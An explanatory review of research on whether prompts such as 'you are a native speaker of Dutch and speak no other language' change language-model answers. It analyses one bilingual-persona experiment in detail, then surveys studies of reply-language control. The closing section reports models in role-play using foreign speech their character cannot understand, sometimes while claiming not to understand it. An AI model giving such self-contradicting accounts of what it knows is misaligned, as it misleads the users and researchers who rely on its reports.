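# Do instructions such as "you are a native speaker and speak no other language" change how language models answer?

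## What does such an instruction ask of a language model?

A language-identity instruction tells a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which languages it speaks and which one is native. A typical example is "you are a native speaker of Dutch and speak no other language". Researchers and developers put such instructions before a conversation and then treat the model's answers as those of a Dutch speaker, a Korean speaker or a bilingual. Experiments can test whether this is justified, but there is more than one question to test, because the instruction can reasonably mean several different things.

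### Why a model takes on a role at all

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It builds a reply one token at a time. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn such a model into a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in books, news articles, computer code and web forums. This takes some grasp of what a novel's characters want and of the style and opinions of each participant in a forum thread. The model can therefore continue a text as many different people, real or invented, whom Marks and colleagues call personas. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. On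 this account, someone using a chatbot is mostly talking to the Assistant, a heavily trained persona among the many the model can produce.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic are unsure how complete the account is, but it can explain why a description of the speaker affects what the speaker writes. The description becomes part of the text that the model has to continue, and Dutch is a likelier continuation once that text has a Dutch speaker in it. They cite a related experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German. The description alone was enough to determine the language of the replies, although the model learned it in training rather than from a prompt.

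Such a description usually goes in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and tells the model what it is and how to behave. System prompts usually define a role, and the title of *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) quotes the standard example. Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, recommends setting a role because "even a single sentence makes a difference". A persona instruction is a sentence that tells the model to be, or to answer as, a certain kind of person. A system prompt doesn't have to include one. The full text of an example on an older Anthropic page, *System prompts*, is "Respond only in Spanish", which sets the language of the reply without specifying who is replying.

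Developers also train models to follow the instructions in their prompts. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave, the assistant must follow all applicable instructions, and those of an application's developer outrank those of its users. A role can imply instructions that nobody states. In one of the document's examples, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the October 2026 update, OpenAI puts more emphasis on intent, saying that models should look past the specific instruction to what the person intends. A model with "you are a native speaker of Dutch" in its prompt is therefore supposed to work out what the writer wanted, which the writer often hasn't stated.

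### The demands inside the sentence

A person who speaks only Dutch has never learned Chinese and cannot read a Chinese newspaper. A multilingual model told that it speaks only Dutch still has whatever Chinese it learned in training, because one set of parameters holds what it learned of all its languages and a system prompt does not change those parameters. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, ran the experiment that bears most directly on these instructions. They used one model whose training data explicitly included Dutch and Chinese (Qwen2.5) and one trained mainly on English (Llama-3.3), and they note that English-centred models can pick up other languages anyway.

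In the monolingual condition of their experiment, Yuan and colleagues told the model, "You are a native speaker of [language] and do not speak any other language." This instruction contains at least four demands.

An instruction such as "you are a native speaker of Dutch and speak no other language" makes four demands of a model. The most modest is to reply in Dutch, which "Respond only in Dutch" would also achieve. The second, a little more ambitious, is to write as a native speaker would, with idioms and phrasing that a Dutch reader would not notice as foreign. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) treats language and style as parts of one character, listing the target language of a multilingual model next to its persona background and its ways of thinking and writing. The third demand is to judge as someone raised with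 the language would, with a Dutch speaker's associations and gut reactions. The fourth comes from the no-other-language clause, which requires the model to lack every language except Dutch.

Unlike the rest of the sentence, that clause requires the model to lack an ability. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses the term "character hallucination" for cases where a model displays knowledge or behaviour that does not fit its persona, as when a Roman senator explains how to fix a printer. A model playing a monolingual Dutch speaker makes the same mistake if it shows that it understands Chinese. Taken literally, the clause may be impossible to obey, because a model cannot delete its Chinese on request. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an assistant given an instruction beyond its capabilities should be open about the problem and then carry out whatever remains, so it ought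 to object to the literal instruction. The problem does not arise if the clause only means that the model should act like someone who doesn't know Chinese.

These demands can require different answers about the same word. Yuan and colleagues asked their models whether words had a positive or a negative connotation, and one of the words was the Mandarin for "bird", *niao* in Roman letters (*vogel* in Dutch). A Dutch speaker who knows no Chinese can judge the word only by its sound, which can itself suggest a positive or negative meaning. Louwerse and Qu (2016), in *Estimating valence from the sound of a word*, found that a nasal sound such as *m* or *n* at the start of a word predicts a negative meaning in Dutch, English and German, but a positive one in Chinese. Dutch speakers also tend to hear unfamiliar Chinese words that begin this way as negative.

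Suppose the system prompt specifies Dutch only, and the question is whether *niao* is positive or negative. A model that only replies in Dutch can translate the word from Chinese, connect birds with pleasant things, and answer *positief*. If it also writes like a native, it may give this answer in a flawless Dutch sentence about birdsong, but it will still have used Chinese. A model that judges the word like a Dutch monolingual should lean towards *negatief* because of the *n*. A model that lacked both Chinese and a Dutch speaker's sense of what sounds suggest would have no basis for an answer, and would guess or reply that it does not know the word.

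The lean towards *negatief* depends on both growing up with Dutch and knowing no Chinese. A Dutch professor of Chinese also grew up with Dutch, but she would think of the bird. Some words are also unsuitable for a test. *Ma fan*, which Yuan and colleagues used as the Chinese for "problem", begins with a nasal and means something unpleasant, so a model should answer "negative" whether it goes by the sound or translates the word. And since the human pattern is only a tendency, one answer to one word is little evidence either way.

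### A label on the model or a label on the user

The words "native speaker" can also describe the user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the research into role-playing, where the prompt assigns a persona to the model, and personalization, where the model takes the user's persona into account.

In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) applied the native-speaker label to the user rather than the model. They collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers and ran them through five models. On questions with an objectively right answer, three of the five were significantly more accurate for the native speakers. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt asking the model to respond as if it were interacting with a native, or a non-native, English speaker. All five models did better for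 the native speakers when the labels were correct, but only two did when the labels were swapped. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) report that three models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users with lower English proficiency, and refused them more often.

So a language label can clearly change a model's answers. But these two experiments are about how a model treats people. A model that gives a non-native speaker worse answers is not pretending to be someone else, so the experiments cannot show that a model told it is Dutch will answer like a Dutch person.

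Users often reveal their background without stating it, and models make poor use of the hints. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which an invented bilingual user showed their command of a second language only through behaviour, such as asking for simpler explanations. Each conversation was followed by a question that mixed the two languages. The two models they examined mostly replied in the language that supplied the question's grammar. When the user was a native English speaker with limited Korean and the question had Korean grammar, one of the models (EXAONE-3.5) chose a suitable language in 2.0% of its replies. If the latest message influences the reply this strongly, a model given a "Dutch" persona and asked questions in Dutch may reply in Dutch because of the questions rather than the persona.

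### Who writes these prompts, and what they need

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, want to know whether models react to words as people do, including whether their reactions vary with native language. Yuan and colleagues wanted to simulate a speaker who meets a word from an unfamiliar language. The clause "speak no other language" is essential to this simulation, because a persona that can translate the word is not such a speaker.

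Other researchers use models as stand-ins for human respondents, giving each simulated respondent a demographic or cultural description. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, say that having a model answer as a native speaker is a common shortcut for bringing out differences between languages or cultures. In their persona condition, they asked the model about personal dilemmas in English, and it answered in English as a native speaker of Korean, Turkish or one of ten other languages. The model mainly had to judge as a native speaker would, without having to reply in that speaker's language.

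Product makers have other priorities. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) gives an elementary-school tutor as its example of a persona and lists convincing game characters among the uses. *Character-LLM* (2023) also describes work on language models as non-player characters, the figures in a game that software controls. A Dutch tutor needs good Dutch. Pretending not to know English may help keep the learner practising, but a tutor that really couldn't follow the learner's English would probably be worse. An innkeeper in a game has to sound right and not offer translations. Neither needs to react to nasal consonants as a Dutch speaker would, so a prompt that works well for a game studio could be useless to a psycholinguist.

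### What would count as a change

Because these purposes differ so much, the question "do such instructions change the answers?" can mean four things, and evidence for one often doesn't apply to another.

On the weakest reading, such an instruction requires only that the model's answers differ from those it gives without a persona. Showing even this takes some care, because models' answers shift with wording that should not matter (prompt sensitivity), so adding almost any sentence might change them. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models questions from five datasets under 162 personas, defined by such things as gender and occupation. They compared the answers with those from an empty persona and with those from 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In every model and on every dataset, answers varied more across the personas than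 across the paraphrases. Personas in general therefore do more than reword the prompt, but this does not settle whether a language identity does.

On a stricter reading, the answers must differ in the predicted direction. Based on the human results on nasal sounds, a Dutch persona should rate unfamiliar words like *niao* lower than a Chinese persona rates comparable Dutch words. If the ratings go the other way or show no consistent direction, the instruction has changed the answers, but not in the way the experimenter wanted.

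A persona's answers can also shift in the right direction without resembling those of any real speaker. Real Dutch speakers only lean towards calling nasal-initial words negative, so a persona that called every such word negative would be a caricature. On a third reading of the instruction, then, the model's answers should match those of real speakers, which nobody can check without data from those speakers. Won and Hu treat the patterns in their results as properties of how one prompts a model, and say that conclusions about language communities would require checking the answers against those of people who speak the languages.

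On the most demanding reading, the instruction requires a change in what the model can draw on, as well as in what it says. An actor playing a man who knows no Chinese still understands a heckler who shouts in Chinese. Similarly, a model could answer *negatief* exactly as often as Dutch people do and still have translated every word first. There is some reason to expect such a gap between what a model says and what it draws on. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) describes simple role prompts as effective on the surface, while a stable personality and consistent behaviour remain hard to guarantee. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests a possible reason. A model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one character at the outset. The description "native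 speaker of Dutch" fits a great many people, most of whom also speak English.

Researchers can hardly tell whether the change goes this deep from a model's answers to the experimenter's own questions. They need questions designed to detect the model using a language it was told it does not speak, or they need to examine its internal activity. Outside researchers can examine that activity only in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. After seeing Llama's answers shift with the stated identity, Yuan and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether the shift reflected anything deeper than "surface-level prompt adaptation", and then examined the model's internal states.

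## What happened when models were told they spoke one language or two?

Yuan and colleagues gave two models two tasks that psychologists had already tried on people. In the shape task, the model reads a made-up word and decides whether it suggests a round or a spiky shape. In the valence task, it decides whether a real word is positive or negative, and in most conditions the word comes from a language that the persona supposedly doesn't speak. Some scores changed a great deal when the system prompt described a bilingual instead of a monolingual, but it is much less clear that the language identity caused the changes.

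### What people hear in words they don't know

The shape task relies on the bouba-kiki effect. When people are asked to match the names *bouba* and *kiki* to a rounded shape and a spiky one, most call the rounded one *bouba*. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler first showed the effect with the words *baluba* and *takete*. It is the best-known case of sound symbolism, a link between how a word sounds and what it suggests.

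The bouba/kiki effect appears across many languages, but its strength varies. Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, played recordings of the two words to 917 speakers of 25 languages and estimated that 72% of people match both words to the expected shapes. The raw figures ranged from 36% of the Romanian speakers to 100% of the Swedish speakers, and Mandarin was one of three languages below 50%. Random choices would match both words correctly only 25% of the time, so even the low figures don't mean that Mandarin speakers match the words to the opposite shapes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *When "Bouba" equals "Kiki"*, also found that people in Taiwan and the United States largely agreed, with some differences in which features of a shape mattered most. A model playing a Mandarin speaker might reasonably show a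 weaker effect than one playing a German speaker, but these results give no reason to expect a reversed effect.

The valence task comes from Louwerse and Qu's work on words that begin with a nasal. They chose 100 Dutch and 100 Chinese words with neutral meanings, half beginning with a nasal, and gave people about two seconds to call each one positive or negative. One group judged words in their own language. A second group read words in the other language, which they didn't know, and a third group heard such words. In all three groups, Chinese speakers leaned towards "positive" for the nasal-initial words and Dutch speakers towards "negative", but the effect was much weaker for unknown words. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for, was 0.54 for familiar words, 0.18 for unknown written words and 0.03 for unknown spoken ones.

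Louwerse and Qu also tested how well a word's sound predicts its valence. They trained a classifier on the sound features of words with clearly pleasant or unpleasant meanings. It classified about 55% of the Dutch words and 57% of the Chinese words correctly, only slightly better than guessing.

The Chinese half of this pattern has less support than the Dutch half. *Names with /i/ Suit Positive Faces* (2025) cites several studies that link nasals to negative valence in Indo-European languages, but only one that links them to positive valence in Chinese. In *The affective iconicity of segment and tone in Standard Chinese* (2026), native speakers' valence ratings of invented words varied with tone and vowels but not with consonants. If nasals had no effect on the answers of a model given a Mandarin persona, that would contradict Louwerse and Qu's result but agree with the 2026 finding.

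These participants are also a problematic model for monolinguals. Louwerse and Qu recruited most of them at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where the default language on campus is English. Most of the "Dutch speakers" and many of the "Chinese speakers" must therefore have known English as well. Because the study compared native languages rather than monolinguals and bilinguals, it predicts how a Dutch persona should differ from a Chinese one, but not how either should change when the prompt says it also speaks English.

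### The prompts, the words and the models

Every system prompt begins by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The monolingual prompts then describe the model as a native speaker of English, Dutch or Mandarin who speaks no other language, and they are written in that language. The bilingual prompts, all written in English, describe it as "a bilingual speaker of English and standard Dutch", or of English and Mandarin Chinese, who speaks no other language. The question that follows is in Dutch or Chinese, is worded identically in the monolingual and bilingual conditions, and asks for a one-word answer.

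For the shape task, Yuan and colleagues used 648 made-up words from *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023), a study of whether models that connect text with images share the bouba-kiki effect. Alper and Averbuch-Elor divided letters into a sharp class (*p, t, k, s, h, x, e, i*) and a round class (*b, d, g, m, n, l, o, u*), with *a* allowed in both. Each word has three syllables, all from one class, and the last syllable repeats the first, as in *kitaki* and *bodubo*. Each class has 18 possible syllables, so it yields 18 × 18 = 324 words. A model that guesses will score about 50%, and one that always answers "round" will score exactly 50%.

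The labels "round" and "spiky" thus follow from the spelling. Earlier research on how people hear speech sounds guided the division into classes, but the labels aren't based on anyone's judgment of the individual words. The division also assumes an English reading of the letters. It separates consonants mainly by voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that distinguishes English *b* from *p*. In pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Roman letters, *b*, *d* and *g* stand for unvoiced sounds. This is a reason to expect a faithful Mandarin persona to agree less with the labels, though again not to reverse them.

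The words in the valence task come from the Affective Norms for English Words, a list of ratings of how pleasant people find each word. Yuan and colleagues labelled each word positive or negative according to its average rating, and translated the list into Dutch and Chinese with Google Translate. The Dutch personas judged Chinese words in pinyin, and the Chinese personas judged Dutch words. The English persona judged English words, so it only had to say whether a familiar word is pleasant.

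The models were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both open-weight with about 70 billion parameters. Both date from 2024, and newer models might behave differently. It is reasonable to give a language model such a task, because Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* that models that handle more than text have intuitions about sound that agree with linguistic research on several kinds of meaning. Whether a stated identity changes those intuitions is an open question.

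### The scores

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference labels. Each "change" column shows the bilingual score minus the monolingual score, in percentage points.

| Model and language | Shapes, monolingual | Shapes, bilingual | Change | Valence, monolingual | Valence, bilingual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 70.52 | – | – | 99.17 | – | – |
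| Llama, Dutch | 64.81 | 51.08 | −13.73 | 56.17 | 49.67 | −6.50 |
| Llama, Chinese | 60.65 | 50.31 | −10.34 | 86.67 | 82.83 | −3.84 |
| Qwen, English | 57.87 | – | – | 96.33 | – | – |
| Qwen, Dutch | 66.20 | 66.51 | +0.31 | 21.00 | 67.50 | +46.50 |
| Qwen, Chinese | 13.43 | 19.29 | +5.86 | 35.50 | 25.83 | −9.67 |

Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the Dutch and Chinese scores as accuracy in the usual sense, because the labels reflect English speakers. They use the scores to measure how far a model's answers shift. From these shifts, they conclude that Llama does better with monolingual prompts, that adding English may disrupt its reasoning about sound, and that Qwen is more sensitive to the stated identity. The preprint appeared in August 2025, and they published the paper with the same figures at a conference in Mumbai that December. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

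All ten shape scores correspond to whole numbers of words out of 648. Llama's drop of 13.73 points in Dutch, for instance, is a fall from 420 matching words to 331. Yuan and colleagues list 1,034 words for the valence task, but no whole number of words out of 1,034 gives 99.17%, one of the reported scores (1,025 would be 99.13% and 1,026 would be 99.23%). All ten valence scores do correspond to whole numbers out of 600, so the model probably judged 600 words. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them or how many were positive. This makes the valence scores harder to interpret, because the score for guessing or for always giving the same answer depends on the proportion of positive words.

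Llama's two bilingual shape scores are 331 (51%) and 326 (50%) out of 648 words. It would score 324 by always answering "round", and guessing would usually give between 46% and 54%, so both scores are what we would expect if the sound of the word had no influence on the answer. Llama may have chosen roughly at random, or it may have given one answer almost every time. The latter would be a bias towards a particular word, such as *rond*, rather than disrupted reasoning about sound. A count of how often Llama gave each answer would show which it did, but the paper doesn't report one.

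### A score far below chance

Qwen's Mandarin persona matched the shape labels for only 87 of the 648 words (13.43%), whereas guessing would have matched about 324. If every reply was a valid "round" or "spiky", Qwen chose the opposite of the label 561 times. Its answers would then show the strongest sound symbolism in the experiment, but in the opposite direction, since reversing them all would give a score of 86.57%, well above Llama's 70.52% in English. No group of people in the studies above shows this reversed pattern.

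The scoring method may provide a more mundane explanation. Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word, and they acknowledge that this penalised synonyms. They partly blame such cases, such as Qwen answering "joyful" instead of "positive", for the 9.67-point drop in Qwen's Chinese valence score. The shape question in Chinese asks for *yuanxing* ("round shape") or *jianxing* ("pointed shape"), so a model that replied *yuan de* ("round") would have understood the question but lost the point. In the paper's illustration of the valence task, the prompt asks for *jiji* ("positive") and the Mandarin persona replies *jiji de*, another form of the same word.

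If Qwen judged shapes as well in Chinese as in Dutch, where it matched about two-thirds of the labels, its 87 matches would mean that only about 130 of its 648 replies were in an acceptable form. That would be a lot of rejected replies, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, so readers can't rule it out. The rise from 87 to 125 matches under the bilingual prompt could equally be a change in how Qwen phrased its answers.

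The ten sample words that Yuan and colleagues print for this task don't resolve the question. Qwen's Mandarin-only persona gets all ten shapes right, while the Chinese-English bilingual persona gets all ten wrong. But over the full list, the Mandarin-only persona has the lower score, with 13% correct, so a random sample of ten of its answers would be extremely unlikely to be all correct. The sample words also can't have come from the list as Alper and Averbuch-Elor describe it, because they have two syllables instead of three, and some contain *w* or *z*, which belong to neither class. One word, *gobo*, is labeled "spiky" even though all its letters are in the round class.

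The reversed answers in the bilingual samples are some evidence that Qwen really inverted the pattern at least sometimes. Yuan and colleagues suggest that English and Chinese intuitions interfered with each other, and connect the result to Louwerse and Qu's finding on nasals. But that finding is about whether a word seems pleasant, not whether it seems round.

Strict scoring is a more awkward problem in the valence task, because it could count a good performance of the persona as a failure. A Dutch speaker who knows no Chinese might well reply that *jian kang* means nothing to her. Qwen's Dutch persona matched only 126 of 600 labels. The published score treats the other 474 replies alike, though some may have been wrong judgments, some synonyms, and some admissions of ignorance, which the no-other-language clause invites.

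### Several changes at once

Even with perfect scoring, it would be hard to attribute the difference between the monolingual and bilingual conditions to the number of languages the persona speaks. The monolingual Dutch prompt is in Dutch and the bilingual Dutch prompt is in English, so persona and instruction language change together. This is a serious confound because an English system prompt followed by a Dutch question may affect a model whatever the prompt's content. The bilingual prompt also omits the word "native" and does not specify which of the two languages the speaker grew up with. Describing each persona in each language would separate the effect of the persona from that of the instruction language.

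The largest change in the table came when Qwen's Dutch persona became a Dutch-English bilingual. Its score for judging the valence of Chinese words written in pinyin rose by 46.50 points, or 279 words. A Dutch speaker who has learned English understands no more Chinese than one who hasn't, so a model playing both roles faithfully should have scored about the same in each. From the table alone, the instruction language and the form of the replies seem at least as likely as the stated identity to explain the jump.

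Qwen's Dutch shape scores show the opposite outcome. The same change of system prompt, to a bilingual identity and English instructions, took Qwen from 429 matching words to 431. Such similar totals can hide different answers. Qwen mismatched 219 words in the first condition and 217 in the second, so it could have changed its answer on as few as 2 words, or as many as 436 if the two sets of mismatches had no words in common. Finding the actual number would require a word-by-word comparison.

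The experiment also lacks a no-persona control. Yuan and colleagues could have asked the same Dutch questions with a system prompt that only called the model a helpful assistant. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Llama's 64.81% on shapes comes from the native-speaker persona or is just how Llama answers questions in Dutch. Both the monolingual and the bilingual versions also contain the no-other-language clause, so the experiment cannot show what the clause adds to the rest of the sentence.

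Finally, each condition used only one wording. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0 so that each prompt would always produce the same answer. This removes one source of noise but doesn't show what would happen if the prompt read "Dutch is your mother tongue and the only language you know". A drop like Llama's 3.84 points on Chinese valence could therefore easily come from the phrasing.

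The experiment still shows that changing the system prompt as a whole can change a model's answers. Within each language, only the system prompt changed, while the question and the words to judge stayed the same. In the Dutch valence task, Qwen's replies changed enough to alter the score on at least 279 words. The experiment doesn't identify which part of the prompt was responsible.

### A Mandarin speaker who could read Dutch

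When Llama was given a persona that spoke only Mandarin and no other language, its answers still matched the English labels for 520 of 600 Dutch words (86.67%). This may be the most informative number in the table, although it has nothing to do with bilingualism.

A person who knows no Dutch could judge the words only by how they look and sound. Louwerse and Qu's classifier, which also had no access to meaning, scored only about 55% on Dutch words after training on thousands of examples. A model that imitated such a person perfectly should therefore score not much above 50%, assuming a roughly even split of positive and negative words, and a high score is evidence that the model is not keeping to the role.

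Llama might conceivably have recognised the words through English. Dutch and English share many cognates, words with the same meaning and a similar form, such as *tomaat* and *tomato*. In *Cross-Language Distributions of High Frequency and Phonetically Similar Cognates*, Schepens, Dijkstra and colleagues (2013) compared 4,192 pairs of common Dutch and English translations and found that 1,104 (about 26%) had similar spellings. If Llama judged that share of the 600 words correctly and guessed the rest, it would score about 63%. To reach 520 matches this way, it would have to recognise about 440 words, or 73% of the list.

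This estimate is rough because the 600 words may include more cognates than everyday vocabulary does, and a word can give a useful hint without being similar enough for Schepens and colleagues to count it. But the gap between 26% and 73% is large, and even if such hints explained it, the answers wouldn't fit the persona, because someone who speaks only Mandarin doesn't know English either. Unless the list had an unusually high share of cognates, Llama almost certainly used knowledge of Dutch or English that it was told it didn't have, and probably of both.

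The bilingual condition supports the same conclusion. A Chinese-English bilingual could notice that the Dutch word *probleem* looks like the English *problem*. If the no-other-language clause had been lowering Llama's score on Dutch words, allowing it to use English should have raised that score, but it fell slightly, from 520 to 497.

With the Dutch persona, Llama matched 56.17% of the labels for Chinese words, close to what sound alone would allow. It may have followed the instruction more closely, or it may just be bad at reading pinyin, and the score can't distinguish the two. The words in the paper's examples have no tone marks, and without them a spelling such as *qu*, which stands for "worm" in the list, can represent several unrelated Mandarin words.

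This also undermines the paper's comparison between Chinese and Dutch identities, because the item language changed along with the persona. With the Chinese persona, Llama was given words in Dutch, which is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet. With the Dutch persona, it was given toneless pinyin. Yuan and colleagues report that Llama's valence score was 30.50 points higher with the monolingual Chinese prompt than with the Dutch one, and suggest that its sense of valence is more sensitive to a Chinese context. But an English-centred model would probably handle the Dutch words better under any identity. The paper's measurements of Llama's internal activity use the same prompts, so they have the same problem.

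In both languages, the models were asked whether the word has a positive or negative meaning, and this wording may have encouraged them to translate it. Louwerse and Qu told their participants that there were no correct answers, which frees people to go by instinct. A prompt that says "you are a helpful assistant" and then asks about a word's meaning may well lead a model to work out that meaning, whatever the prompt says about its native language.

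Qwen's sample answers are slightly better evidence that the instruction worked. Its Mandarin-only persona called *dood* ("death") and *rover* ("robber") positive, which is hard to explain if it translated them. It also called *angst* and *probleem* negative and *restaurant* and *intellect* positive, words that an English speaker would recognise. Someone who knew English but not Dutch might answer in roughly this way. However, these are a few examples chosen by the researchers, and Qwen's overall score of 35.50% is too far below chance to be explained by ignorance of Dutch alone.

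### The nasal examples

Yuan and colleagues argue that Qwen's answers follow the human pattern for words that begin with a nasal. They point to the word for "problem", which Qwen called positive under the Dutch prompts and negative under the monolingual Chinese prompt, "matching the native intuitions of each linguistic group".

The example seems to show the reverse. The Dutch persona was given *ma fan*, not *probleem*, and Qwen answered *positief*, although both the sound and the meaning of *ma fan* should lead to a negative answer. The Chinese persona was given *probleem*, which begins with *p*, so the finding on nasals doesn't apply.

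The paper prints Qwen's answers to ten Chinese and ten Dutch words, and only one word in each set begins with a nasal. Under the monolingual Dutch prompt, Qwen called nine of the ten Chinese words negative. The exception was *ma fan*, the one predicted to be negative because of its nasal. In the Dutch set, the Chinese persona called *made* ("maggot") positive, as predicted. But it called seven of the ten Dutch words positive, including *dood* ("dead"), so the *m* may not have affected its answer to *made*. In the paper's illustration, a Dutch persona answers *negatief* to *niao*, which also fits the prediction.

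Three words can't establish a tendency that is weak even in people. A better test would compare, within each persona, how often the model answers "positive" to words that begin with a nasal and to words that don't. Yuan and colleagues must have the data for this, but they report only overall agreement with the English labels. Neutral words like those Louwerse and Qu used would also improve the test, because a hidden translation of a neutral word wouldn't help the model choose an answer.

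## Does a model told it speaks no other language stop using the ones it knows?

A model told it speaks only Dutch should neither write Chinese nor understand it. It is easy to check whether the model writes Chinese, but harder to check whether it understands it, because a reply in the right language can still depend on a hidden translation, as the answers of Llama's Mandarin-only persona probably did.

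### The language of the reply

When a conversation stays in one language, models nearly always reply in it. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated 182 English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and gave them to five models. Without a language switch, at least 98% of each model's replies were in the language of the conversation. A model with a Dutch persona that answers Dutch questions in Dutch would therefore almost certainly have done so without the persona.

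Kim and colleagues created a conflict by having the user change language in the last message. When the user switched from English to another language, all five models replied in the new language 88% to 99% of the time. When the user switched from another language back to English, GPT-5 replied in English 95.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 73.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 51.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ mostly continued in the earlier language, replying in English only 7.7% and 0.8% of the time.

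The researchers then put an explicit rule in the system prompt of three of these models: "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message." It made almost no difference. GPT-5 went from 95.1% to 94.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.7% to 7.1%, and Command R+ from 0.8% to 0.7%. The models could write English, and Kim and colleagues found that their accuracy on the tasks held up after a switch, so they had understood the message but kept to their usual policy. The test used one wording, on models from 2025 or earlier with extended reasoning off. An instruction that names the language, like "Respond only in Spanish", might work better than a rule the model has to apply to each new message.

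PULSE, the benchmark that Jang and colleagues built from conversations with invented bilingual users, sets up a different conflict. A reply passes if it uses the grammar of the user's native language or, for users with native-level command of both languages, the grammar of the question. The benchmark has equal numbers of users for each native language and each of three proficiency levels, so a model that ignored the user and always copied the question's grammar would pass in four cases out of six, or 66.7%.

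The models did about that well. On conversations with new users, EXAONE-3.5 passed 63.7% of the time and Qwen-3.5 64.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer commercial model, passed 63.2% of the time when it had to infer the user's profile and then apply a stated policy for choosing the language. When the researchers gave it the profile directly, it passed 78.2% of the time, which closed about a third of the gap between copying the question and a perfect score. Training the two open-weight models on such choices raised their pass rates to 85.4% and 86.6%, higher than any of the prompts did. But a perfect score may not be exactly what users want. When Jang and colleagues asked 25 Korean-English bilinguals to pick suitable replies, only 70.6% of their choices met the benchmark's criterion.

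Even a direct request for a reply language can fail fairly often. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), human reviewers read 972 replies to prompts that each requested a particular language. They judged that 61.4% complied, 15.4% were in another language and 9.5% mixed languages. Most of the rest were in no particular language, such as a single letter choosing an option.

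None of these experiments told the model that it was itself a native speaker of any language. They tested more direct ways of controlling the reply language, and the model often replied in the language of the conversation anyway. A persona that only implies a reply language is unlikely to work better than an explicit rule, so a researcher who wants Dutch replies to English questions should probably ask for them and then check.

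### Speech that a character cannot understand

Comprehension is a more serious problem for the no-other-language clause. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested it in a role-playing game where software tracks who is present and which languages each character knows, and a language model writes one character's lines. The "curse of knowledge" is the difficulty people have setting aside what they know when thinking about someone who knows less.

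In the main version of the test, the system prompt contains a description of the character and a structured record of the scene. In the scene, someone says something in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, none of which is on the character's list of languages. The record includes the foreign sentence, so the model can read it. A companion who missed the remark then asks the character about it in English. A character who doesn't know Spanish should say that it was something in Spanish, or that they have no idea.

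If the character instead mentions a warehouse, the model may have translated the sentence, or it may have guessed, since warehouses are common hiding places in games. To tell which, Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden object and its location. In one published pair, from a variant where the character is out of earshot, someone says that the glove is in the church or, in the other version, that the broom is in the stairwell. Qwen3.5-9B had its character report the matching object and place in each version, so the model must have taken the answer from speech the character couldn't hear.

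Zhang measures net use, which is the share of replies that name the object or place from their own version minus the share that name the object or place from the other version. The pair above scores 1 − 0 in both versions, which is 100 percentage points. A model that always guesses "the stairwell" would score 1 − 0 in the broom version and 0 − 1 in the glove version, for an average of zero. Because such guesses cancel out, net use measures only how much the model uses the hidden fact.

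Across 11 open-weight models and 288 scenes, net use of speech in a language the character didn't know was 66.7 points, and no model scored below 45. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies got the right object or place. Human annotators almost always agreed with the automatic scoring on a sample of 790 replies.

The models generally understood the situation. When Zhang asked each one in a separate call, out of character, whether the character could understand what was said, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes. In the scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, no lower than overall. The eleventh model, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character understood, so its leaks may come from misreading the scene. Some replies contradicted themselves outright, such as one whose speaker says,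 "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

The effect depended considerably on how the prompt described the limit. Listing the languages a character speaks changed net use by less than 5 points in exploratory comparisons with scenes that left the character's languages out. Marking the speech as something the character did not understand lowered net use by 21.6 points. Stating plainly that the character does not speak the language was the most effective of these, lowering net use by 32.7 points, or about half. Even with that statement, net use fell below 20 points for only three of the 11 models and stayed between 39 and 69 for six.

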